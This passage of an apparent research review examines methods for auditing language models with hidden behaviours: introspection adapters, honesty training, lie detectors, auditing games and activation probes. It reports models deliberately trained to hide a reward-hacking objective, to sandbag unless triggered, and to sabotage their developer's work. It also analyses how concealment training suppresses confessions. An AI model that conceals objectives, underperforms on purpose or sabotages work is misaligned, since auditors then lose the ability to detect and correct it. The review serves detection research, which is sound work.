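(The overall gain compares each method at its best point in training, so it need not equal the average of the four.)

With averaging, three of the configurations reach 23% or 24%, while models trained on documents with KTO stay below 9%. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that these models differ too much from those the adapter trained on. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the adapter does much worse only when document training and KTO are combined. It does about equally well on document-trained models with SFT and transcript-trained models with KTO, so neither document training nor KTO alone can be the reason.

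Boëlle and colleagues call documents with KTO the most challenging setting in AuditBench, which is true for their adapters. But the investigator agent has the most trouble with transcripts and KTO, and text completion is very effective on the models that adapters handle worst. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 82.6% is the success rate of an agent with ten guesses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while 9% is the share of correct answers from a much smaller Qwen. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that text completion and adapters fail on different models.

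If so, an auditor should use both, especially since she usually doesn't know how a habit got into the model. Suppose she runs one investigation with an introspection adapter and another with scaffolded text completion, and that their successes are independent. The chance that at least one finds the habit is then

1 − (1 − 0.59)(1 − 0.58) = 0.83

The combined success rate could exceed 83% if the two methods succeed on different models, but the second investigation adds almost nothing if they succeed on the same ones. In both cases, the auditor has 20 guesses to check instead of 10.

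It may be better to run two separate investigations than to give one agent both text completion and the adapter. Extra information can keep an agent from using a strategy that works, as happened with the agent given the Petri reports. In the experiments on people, adding a weakened brain measure to a sound one likewise made the test less accurate. For transcript-trained models with KTO, though, text completion would add little, and the adapter is more promising. Averaging brought its largest gain on these models, but more than three-quarters of the answers still failed to name the habit.

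### Making a concealing model more honest

An auditor could also try to make a model more honest in general, or to detect when it is lying. Wang and colleagues compared both approaches in a November 2025 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. They used 32 model organisms, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research papers.

The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that simple methods did best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five settings. Wang and colleagues also trained models to admit an earlier false answer, which raised the share to 52%. In three of the five settings, the models had been specially trained to lie, and the new training examples were unrelated to those lies.

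The researchers had less success with a separate section of the answer reserved for honesty, an idea close to OpenAI's confessions. They trained this section only to contain the truth, yet the models told the same lies in it as elsewhere. The method did no better than training the whole model to be more honest and then asking for an honest answer.

Honesty training has a practical advantage over an introspection adapter because it doesn't require hundreds of models with known habits. But it left about a third of the answers dishonest. Like the training that Li and colleagues tried, it may also do little to reveal a habit that the model cannot describe.

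Wang and colleagues could detect lies by asking the model, in a separate question, whether its earlier statement was true. This method had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.88, so models that had learned to lie in one context could still identify their lies in another. As with text completion, the concealment seems to have been largely limited to the kind of answer that the training covered.

This interpretation assumes that the models knew they were lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute question that assumption. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. They examined seven families of public model organisms and, for most, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The models' creators had usually checked that the behavior appeared, but not that any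 consistent belief lay behind it. Cooney and colleagues therefore consider earlier results hard to interpret, whether or not the lie detectors seemed to work. They built 13 new model organisms whose hidden beliefs they could verify. The same doubt applies to AuditBench's transcript-trained models, most of which never confessed reliably in the first place. Some may not have known what they were doing.

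Models trained to lie may also lie differently from models that lie on their own. In August 2026, Anthropic tested lie detectors in 12 settings where open-weight models came up with their own lies. Detectors fine-tuned for the purpose reached an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The lower range is more relevant to an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding. A lie detector also needs a statement to assess, but a model can conceal a habit by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

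## Auditing games with hidden objectives and hidden abilities

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden objective or ability, and a blue team tries to find out what it is. A benchmark such as AuditBench uses a fixed set of models, all of which have a hidden behavior. In a game, the red team can choose what to hide with the blue team's methods in mind, and can add harmless models as decoys. The blue team has limited time to decide which of the conflicting evidence to believe, so a game tests its judgment as well as its tools.

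However, games produce few results, so each one is more like a case study than a measurement. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer, and that there are too few expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

### A model that plays to its grader

In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of one such game, in which the model's secret was an objective rather than a single habit. Many language models learn partly from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers in place of human raters. A model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 such flaws, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it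 belongs there. They trained a version of Claude to exploit these flaws and then to hide this when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed despite a long effort.

This is weaker evidence for the value of access than it looks. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data. When Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent, tools for reading activations and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The game therefore doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough, and outside auditors often have only the weights.

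The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Rebuilding the model in the open

Outside researchers couldn't examine the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B and published the result (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained Llama on invented documents about the 52 flaws. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of them, holding out the other five. The model came to exploit those five more often too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a set of separate exploits.

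The last stage trained the model to conceal its objective. One of the invented flaws is that reward models give very low scores to any answer that admits to flaws in the training process, so hiding the objective also helps the model pursue it.

Before the concealment training, an automated questioner easily obtained confessions. Afterward, confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret or wrote the first words of the model's answer. The model still exploited the flaws as often as before. In one conversation, the user asks why the model gave a number both as a percentage and as odds. The version without concealment training attributes this to a bias in the reward models and cites an invented Oxford study, while the version with the training answers only that it finds the format helpful.

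The concealment also spread to kinds of text that the training didn't cover. On AuditBench, models often revealed their habits when they wrote the user's next message or continued a raw text. The original Claude model also revealed something about the reward model's biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote as the user, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant". In the reconstruction, Sheshadri and colleagues found that both methods worked before the concealment training but almost never worked afterwards.

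One possible reason is that the reconstruction's concealment training compared confessions and evasions that the model itself had produced, while the AuditBench models got no such feedback on their own answers. But the models also differ in what they hide and how they learned it, and no experiment has varied only the source of the answers.

### Sixteen habits without the reason for them

Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to the reconstruction and asked it 100 general questions. The answers identified 16 of the 52 implanted behaviors, compared with 2 without the adapter. The researchers had trained 15 of the 16 directly, and the model had picked up the other by generalizing. None of the answers mentioned that the model was trying to score well with reward models.

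A behavior counted if it came up in any of the 100 answers, and the total of 16 doesn't account for false reports. Still, 16 is a good result for an adapter trained to name only one behavior per model. That training may also explain what the adapter missed, because the answers it imitated described what a model does, such as bringing up tidal pools, and hardly ever a purpose behind several different habits.

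### An honest persona that reviews the answer

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested a different adapter on the same reconstruction. Their adapter is off while the model answers a user. It is then switched on, and a short instruction tells the model to review what it just wrote. The model writes the review as an "honest persona" and ends it with a verdict of PASS or FAIL. Because the adapter is off when the model answers, training it can't change those answers.

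To produce training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to provoke a fault. For example, a task might ask for comments on a user's essay, with the second set telling the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model being trained answered under one of the two sets. Claude, which could see both versions, then wrote the review an honest model should give. The aim was to teach the persona to report things that a reader could not learn from the answer alone.

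Dietz and colleagues report 96% accuracy with the adapter against a baseline of 0%, but the two figures measure different things. Without the adapter, the model reported 0% of its flawed answers (those that exploit an invented bias). The 96% is an average over flawed and clean answers. On that average, the model without the adapter scores 50%, because it labels every answer clean and is right about the clean half.

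| Reviewer | Flawed answers failed | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama is the more informative comparison. It knew nothing of the invented biases and still marked almost half of the flawed answers as failing, presumably because an unexpected movie recommendation looks odd to any careful reader. The persona's lead over an uninformed reviewer is about 24 points. Some of that lead could come from the review training, which might make any model better at noticing oddities. Testing an ordinary Llama with the same review training would show how much, but Dietz and colleagues don't report such a test.

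Detection here means a FAIL verdict, whatever reason the persona gives. The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge than the verdicts. In one, the persona says the model mentioned a country's population because its reward model favors this, and in others it names the invented Oxford study. Some reviews describe the trick correctly but defend it as legitimate, and these count as misses. Dietz and colleagues don't report what share of the reviews name the right bias.

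The training data seems to have had little in common with the test, and none of it contained the invented biases. In one version, an ordinary Llama generated all the answers, and the topics included exploiting rewards. In the other, the reconstruction itself generated the answers, and Dietz and colleagues left out that topic and three related ones. The adapters trained on the two versions both scored 96.0%, so familiarity with the topic doesn't explain the result. However, both were trained on top of the model they were later tested on, while the introspection adapter's training did not include that model. An auditor would need to train a new persona for each model she examined.

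The figure is also the highest score from the two to four instructions that Dietz and colleagues tried for each version, and they trained each version only once. When they left the adapter off while the model reread its answer, so that the persona worked from the same activations that had produced the answer, accuracy fell to 84.8% and 87.3%. The best results therefore come from a model that rereads its answer with altered weights, which is not quite the same as reporting on the processing that produced it.

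In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, Dietz and colleagues tried to distinguish the model's knowledge of its own reasoning from superficial clues. They swapped the instructions, so that answers written under provoking instructions appeared under neutral ones and vice versa. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a persona trained on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained on another model's answers, which can't reflect Gemma's reasoning. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. As they acknowledge, the split is approximate, and it doesn't show how much of the 96% on the larger model comes from such knowledge.

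The persona also did badly at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case an honest persona would have nothing to report.

### Five models that may be holding back

The UK AI Security Institute built its game around a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team supplied five models, two of which were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Each of these two imitated a weaker model unless its input contained a particular trigger, which restored its performance and proved that it still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

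The blue team, three or four people, had 160 hours of work between them for a first phase without training the models and 80 hours for a second phase with it. To win, they had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%, with readable evidence for every accusation. They lost both phases:

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
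|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified one of the five models correctly and wrote that only Cedar was fit for release. In the second it got two right, while coin tosses would average two and a half. The team probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded confidence, but it was still wrong about which models to suspect. Its most striking mistake was Yew, which, apart from the padding, was a copy of the small model the team had been given as a trustworthy reference. The team expected more of a larger model and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

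In an easier trial game, the same kind of team accused no harmless models, caught one sandbagger and became moderately suspicious of the other. The harmless models in that game had no odd habits, and the sandbaggers had learned from a model told to underperform, which sometimes makes obviously intentional mistakes. The decoys and closer imitation in the harder game seem to explain much of the difference in results.

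The blue team also tried to get the models to incriminate themselves, but this didn't help. Later analysis found that the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the harmless models. This isn't clear evidence that concealment training works, because Cedar and Oak may have had nothing to confess. Taylor and colleagues think the two models may have learned to imitate a weaker model as a reflex, without any conception of themselves as underperforming.

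### What one correct example did

Shenoy and colleagues write that ten earlier methods all failed to identify these sandbaggers reliably, which is a fair summary of the game. They also write that their adapter gives a signal where existing methods found none, but this is wrong because Taylor and colleagues had a method that worked well on both models.

It was a form of fine-tuning. For each test, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on one transcript of Claude solving a problem that the model had struggled with, then ran the test again. This restored full performance in both sandbaggers on every task where they had been holding back, and it is how the blue team caught Cedar. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to try the method there. The team had trained Oak on other tasks, seen no effect on its hacking, and dropped its correct accusation that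 Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried the method on the hacking challenges after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they believe would have convinced the team.

The method has a weakness as a detector because it can also help harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Nearly every model became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always makes the same moves and a model can win by copying the example. The size of a gain can also be misleading. Oak's trigger added only 13 points, while the training added 35.

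A developer may be able to measure what a model can do without determining whether it was sandbagging, by training every model on a correct example before testing it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* calls this a reliable way to eliminate sandbagging, but says detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behavior. The method requires permission to train the model and a task with a clearly correct solution, which open-ended research often lacks. It may also work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons than on one that sandbags only when triggered.

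The introspection adapter found less. With it attached, 33.0% of answers from Cedar and Oak reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. How much this gap means depends on how harmless models would answer. Shenoy and colleagues chose an adapter whose training had included sandbagging models because this improved the result. The answers mostly repeated that training. A typical one said that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which is the right kind of behavior but the wrong subject and trigger. A few answers described sandbagging in general, which is closer to the truth about Cedar, though the adapter had not been trained to give such answers. With Oak, the adapter often reported the decoy habits instead.

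### A game without concealment

A more recent game gives some idea of how an audit goes when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly.

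The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but for the other two this evidence disappeared from the overall summary and the average scores, because all five models misbehaved in many minor ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In some, the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues note that training the models to hide their intentions would make such statements harder to obtain.

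### Symptoms and objectives

Samuel Marks, who led the research on the first game, told VentureBeat that a motive is not always easy to infer from the behavior it produces. In the reconstruction, for example, an auditor with the adapter's list would know that the model adds certain kinds of detail where they don't belong. She would not know that, according to an invented study, reward models give higher scores to responses with those details. If the developer trained away all 16 habits, 36 others would remain, and the model might exploit any new flaw it learned about.

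The model could still describe its objective after concealment training, though. Dietz and colleagues also switched on the honest persona in an empty conversation and asked about hidden objectives or biases. In many cases it said that its reward model was biased and listed habits, such as asking for tips in German. In one answer, it said that its reward model had penalized any admission of training flaws, so it had developed a hidden objective of avoiding the subject. They publish examples rather than a success rate, and the question itself suggested that there might be an objective. An introspection adapter might do better if its training included models whose habits serve an objective, and if auditors asked about objectives as well as habits, but Shenoy and colleagues have not tested this.

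An auditor could also look inside the model for what connects the habits on her list. Sheshadri and colleagues found a single feature in the reconstruction's activations that responds when the model cites a country's population, recommends a movie or urges the user to vote. It also responds to the invented documents about reward models. But in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor would learn little from its usual meaning. They did not run an auditing game on the reconstruction, and they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

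## Whether concealment training removes the knowledge or blocks the report

The rebuilt auditing-game model stopped confessing after its concealment training, yet it named 16 of its habits once Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter. In that model, at least, the training had not erased everything the model could say about itself. In general, concealment training could produce silence in three ways:

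1. The information is absent. Training has removed whatever the model could have put into words, and the habit survives only as a reflex.
2. The report is blocked. The model still forms the information when an auditor asks, but later processing keeps it out of the answer.
3. The information is out of reach. The model uses it when acting on the habit, but the parts of the network that compose an answer about the model never receive it.

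These hypotheses predict different results when an auditor attaches an adapter and asks a general question:

| Hypothesis | Very small adapter | Full adapter trained on other models | Activations during the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | No sign of the habit |
| Blocked | Works if it acts early enough | Works | The habit appears, then fades |
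| Out of reach | Mostly fails | Works only if it can build a new route | The habit appears too late or not at all |

"No better than guessing" has an exact meaning here. If the adapter gets no information from the model, it gives the same mix of answers whatever the model's habit is. Let q_i be the share of answers that name habit i. Over N models with N different habits, the average verbalization rate is then

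(q_1 + q_2 + … + q_N) / N ≤ 1/N

because the shares cannot add up to more than one if each answer names one habit. For the 14 habits in AuditBench the limit is 7.1%, and real guessing should do worse, since many of an adapter's wrong answers name habits from its own training set. The best adapters that Boëlle and colleagues trained reached 23% or 24% in three of the benchmark's four configurations. A lenient grader might accept one answer for two similar habits, but that would only double the limit. For most of these configurations, then, the information cannot be absent from all the models. In the fourth, which combines document training with KTO, the rate of just under 9% is too close to the limit to tell.

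### What a very small adapter can do

Shenoy and colleagues tested how small an introspection adapter can be on Qwen3-14B. The smallest was a bias vector, which adds the same list of numbers to the activations at layer 20 of 40 for every input. It raised the rate of correct reports 2.38-fold. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the full rank-16 adapter, which covered every layer.

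These results matter because such small adapters can store very little information. The bias vector is the same for every model, so it cannot specify which habit a particular model has. A rank-1 adapter adds B(Ax) to a layer's output, where Ax is a single number, so it always pushes along the direction B and only the strength changes from word to word. The details of a correct report must come from the model itself. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that adapters elicit an ability the model already has, which is what the blocking hypothesis predicts.

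The bias vector is weaker evidence than the 2.38-fold increase suggests. In the paper's other tests on Qwen3, fewer than 10% of answers were correct without an adapter. If the same was true here, the vector raised the rate to less than 24%. Part of the gain could also come from pushing every model toward the same common guess, such as that it plays down safety risks, which would be correct for many of the harmful roleplay models. The test models also had no concealment training, so the result mainly helps explain why ordinary models say so little about their habits.

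A single-layer adapter worked best near the middle of the network, and performance fell when it was placed later. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode" and that enough layers must follow for this to affect the answer. They checked one example with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to turn an earlier layer's activations into words. The model had learned to add a caution label about imagined hazards and protective gear to every sentence. When it answered a question about itself without an adapter, words related to this habit appeared in its activations but faded before the final layers. With a rank-1 adapter at layer 20, they persisted through the final layer.

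Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, saw a similar fading in a different task. They added a concept, such as death or bread, to a model's activations while it processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the concept and asked the model whether anyone had injected one. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had injected nothing. But the logit lens showed a strong "yes" around layer 60 of 64, which shrank in the last two or three layers. Adding a document about how such introspection might work raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms, but on Llama 3.3 70B the same document made the answers less accurate. Since nobody had trained these models to conceal injected concepts, some blocking seems to occur in ordinary chat models, and concealment training may simply strengthen it.

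### Reports of concealed habits

The two AuditBench models from the base-model test are more direct evidence, because both had been trained to conceal their habits and neither admitted its habit when questioned. With an adapter, they reported their habits (favoring Anthropic's researchers and faking programming solutions) in 22% and 26% of answers. When the habit was already in the base model, the rates were 8% and 10%.

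The lower pair of figures is in some ways more impressive. To get them, Shenoy and colleagues made many copies of the concealing model, gave each copy a further habit, and trained the adapter to name the new one. The old habit was never the right answer, so this training should have made the adapter less likely to name it, but it still appeared in about one answer in ten. If concealment training had removed the information, even the first pair of figures should have been close to zero.

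Shenoy and colleagues do not report a control for how often the same adapters attribute these habits to models that lack them. Their grader overlooks differences in detail, so it might have accepted a vague claim of overly positive feedback as a report of favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers. A lucky guess seems less likely for faked programming solutions.

An instruction to conceal something can block a model's report while leaving the knowledge almost intact. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three models that were given a benign or malign hidden directive and, in some runs, an instruction not to disclose it. A probe trained to separate the two kinds of directive in runs without this instruction classified every case correctly in runs with it, in all three models. The instruction did shift the activations, but nearly perpendicular (84.9°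 to 94.0°) to the direction that separates benign from malign, so it barely affected that information. Training could do more damage than an instruction, because it changes the weights that produce the information. Even so, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) cautions that a model trained to keep a word secret may still have it in its activations.

If adapters mostly remove a block on reporting, the original network should do most of the computation that produces a report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* tests this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. The adapters in this study are used to judge whether fine-tuning has made a model safer or riskier. The final judgment depended mainly on the original weights in the late layers, and less on the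 adapter's output.

### Accurate choices with inaccurate reports

A model can also act on information that its reports do not reflect. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights p between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option x with the higher value of

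U(x) = Σ p_i (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where min_i and max_i are the limits of attribute i. The training examples showed only the choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not work them out from common sense.

Atkinson and colleagues inferred the weights the model was using from its choices, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. After 1,000 training steps, the inferred weights correlated at 0.82 with the true ones, but the stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the inferred ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. At 1,000 steps, the model had the information and used it to choose, but mostly did not use it to describe itself.

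The location of the information in the network seems to explain this. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the later version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which reports its preferences badly when all 40 layers can change. Fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, but fine-tuning only later layers did not. They suggest that the model already has machinery for putting preferences into words, which can use a preference only if an earlier layer supplies it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) explains a different failure in a similar way, suggesting that a signal may be present in a model with too few layers left to turn it into an answer.

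An introspection adapter has a related limitation. With a fine-tuning change Δ and an adapter BA, a layer computes

h = Wx + Δx + BAx

The term the adapter adds to a layer's output depends on the layer's input x, not on Δ, the change fine-tuning made to that layer's weights. The adapter can therefore respond to a trained behavior only if fine-tuning in an earlier layer, or an earlier word in the conversation, has changed x. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* proposes an adapter that also takes Δx as a separate input, and this adapter was generally better than the standard design at reporting unintended changes in safety. Some information that the standard adapter cannot access is therefore available to an adapter with a different design.

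Information that appears in a model's last layers can reach the first layers only through the words the model writes. This may explain why the 32B model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse, when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing before it answered. That was a single training run, but it gives auditors a reason to have a model work through some examples before they ask it to describe its habits.

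### Telling the two kinds of reporter apart

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting that does not require reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a new character, with one adapter built on the 1,000-step model and the other on the 3,000-step model. Both chose well, but only the second reported its preferences accurately.

To find which parts of an adapter affect an answer, a researcher could switch them off one at a time, which is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies what each part adds to the activations by a gradient, the rate at which the answer changes when that contribution changes slightly. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, so Atkinson and colleagues ran the adapter at seven strengths between off and full and averaged the results:

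a = (1/7) Σ δ_k g_k

Here δ_k is the part's contribution at strength k, and g_k is the gradient of the difference between the model's answer at that strength and its answer with the full adapter. They calculated these scores once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists by their cosine:

similarity = (a_choice · a_report) / (|a_choice| |a_report|)

For example, if an adapter's three parts score 4, 1 and 0 for choices and 4, 0 and 1 for reports, the similarity is 0.94, because the same part has by far the highest score in both tasks. If the report scores are instead 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is 0.06.

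The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In accurate reporters, the scores for both tasks peaked at layer 38. In inaccurate ones, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. This fits the out-of-reach hypothesis well, since the information used for choices enters 11 layers too late for the report. Atkinson and colleagues also tested the estimates directly by keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task and running the model on the other. The results were consistent with the estimates. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

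The two groups' scores overlap, so the score cannot classify a single model, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is not strong evidence of an inaccurate report. The 32 pairs are also not fully independent, because every accurate reporter was built on one version of the model and every inaccurate one on the other. The similarity may therefore partly reflect other differences between the two versions. Within the 1,000-step version, characters with a higher similarity tended to get more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20.

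None of these models was trained to conceal anything. Their inaccurate reports were a by-product of learning to choose, so the experiment shows that a model can behave consistently and still describe itself wrongly when nothing is blocking the report. It does not show that concealment training moves information to later layers.

Anthropic describes a small set of representations in Claude, called the J-space, that the model can report and use flexibly for many tasks. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes that these representations occupy a band of intermediate layers. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using them, it lost more complex abilities but could still hold a normal conversation. A habit of tone or wording may therefore often stay outside the part of the model that its reports draw on.

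### Habits tied to a trigger

A habit that is always active can affect a model's self-description in a fairly simple way. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning a model on risky choices adds nearly the same vector to its activations whatever it reads, whether that is a question about its attitude to risk or a choice between two lotteries. Bozoukov and colleagues found that their vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common. When they swapped the two vectors, at most 22% of answers described the model's habit. When they removed the part of the risk vector that it shared with the code vector, at least 92% of answers were still correct.

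This seems to conflict with the finding that a single bias vector helped Shenoy's models report many different habits. The results are compatible if the bias vector causes the model to describe itself and the habit's own vector supplies the content. If concealment training blocked only the self-description, the content would remain and an adapter could elicit it.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to choose riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned the rule almost perfectly, but it did worse than before training on questions about whether it had such a backdoor. Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports on the same task with other models, so not all models fail this way. Surprisingly, a constant vector was enough to produce the conditional behavior. Wang and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that the vector makes the model detect something in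 the trigger that points toward risk. If so, a general question without the trigger gives the model nothing to detect, and it forms no information about its risky behavior that could be blocked.

Adapters can sometimes recover hidden information. Goel and colleagues got an adapter to name hidden topics without the secret code, but none of their adapters could report the code itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) calls the ability to report such a code backdoor self-awareness. The introspection adapter that Kutsyk and Zieliński tested was much less reliable, and it almost stopped reporting one triggered habit when they changed only the settings used to fine-tune the model. The model had still learned the habit, so an adapter's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. Boëlle and colleagues likewise found that adapters do worse on models fine-tuned with a different learning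 rate or for a different length of time.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, SAR, elicited reports of triggered habits that the introspection adapter missed. But SAR takes the habit's direction from fine-tuning data that contains the trigger, so it activates something during self-description that a general question may never activate. Its success shows that the information was in the model, but not that anything was blocking the report.

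### What an adapter could not undo

For most models with concealment training, the best explanation is that the training blocks the report and leaves the knowledge in place. Among the transcript-trained AuditBench models that Boëlle and colleagues tested, the stronger concealment method, KTO, hardly lowered the rate of correct reports. This fits the idea that the adapter acts before the block, because a stronger block would then make little difference.

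Among the document-trained models, however, the rate was much lower with KTO. The information had probably not disappeared, because text completion usually exposed the habits of the corresponding Llama models. The adapter seems to have been unable to access it during a conversation, though it remained available when the model continued a document. Triggered habits fit the same hypothesis when the question doesn't include the trigger. The information is most plausibly absent in the sandbaggers Cedar and Oak, which may never have represented themselves as underperforming.

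An adapter can amplify or redirect information that the model forms while it answers. It could not undo concealment training that left the model performing a behavior with no internal description of it. A standard adapter also could not easily recover a behavior that did not affect the activations while the model answered any question about itself. The auditor would then have to find a situation that triggers the behavior, or compare the model's weights with those of an earlier version.

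Another difficult case would be a model that had come to believe a false account of itself. Li and colleagues found that honesty training teaches a model to report what it believes, even when the belief is wrong. An adapter might similarly lead a model to sincerely report the wrong habit. The experiments above do not test this.

A more direct test would attach the same adapter to a model before and after its concealment training. If the training only blocked the report, the adapter should work about equally well both times. If the adapter did much worse afterward while the behavior stayed as strong, the training would have either removed the information or made it inaccessible to the adapter. A method that works outside ordinary conversation, such as text completion, could then help distinguish these two cases.

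## Probes and activation readers, and training against them

An introspection adapter works only if the audited model gives an answer about itself, which is the step that concealment training targets. An auditor can avoid that step by reading the model's activations with a linear probe, the logit lens or an activation oracle. Her choice depends partly on how much she already knows about what the model might be hiding.

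### A probe needs labeled examples

A linear probe takes a model's activations at one layer, h, multiplies them by weights of its own, w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The auditor treats p as the probability that the text has some property, and flags the text if p is above a threshold she has chosen. To find w and b, she needs labeled examples, such as answers from models with a certain habit and answers from models without it. A probe can therefore test only for habits she already suspects.

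A probe with thousands of weights can also reach high accuracy by memorizing its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. One linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy but also got 71.2% of the random labels right. The 26-point difference is a better guide than the 97.2% to what the probe found in the activations.

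A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, as Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that a linear probe can't read the property where the researchers looked (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

### The logit lens gives a list of words

The logit lens needs no labeled examples. To choose its next word, a model multiplies the activations of its last layer by a table W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, applies the same table to the activations of an earlier layer:

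scores = h W

In the largest version of GPT-2, this turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If "moon" ranks near the top in a middle layer while the model refuses to name a secret word, the auditor has a good candidate for that word.

The post's author warns that the logit lens reveals only part of what the activations contain. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. The logit lens is also better suited to finding a secret word than a habit such as playing down car safety, which no single token expresses. The auditor would have to guess the habit from a list of related words.

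### An oracle answers questions

An activation oracle can describe a habit in a sentence. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. She then writes a question for the oracle, preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one recorded vector v to the oracle's own activation h:

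h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

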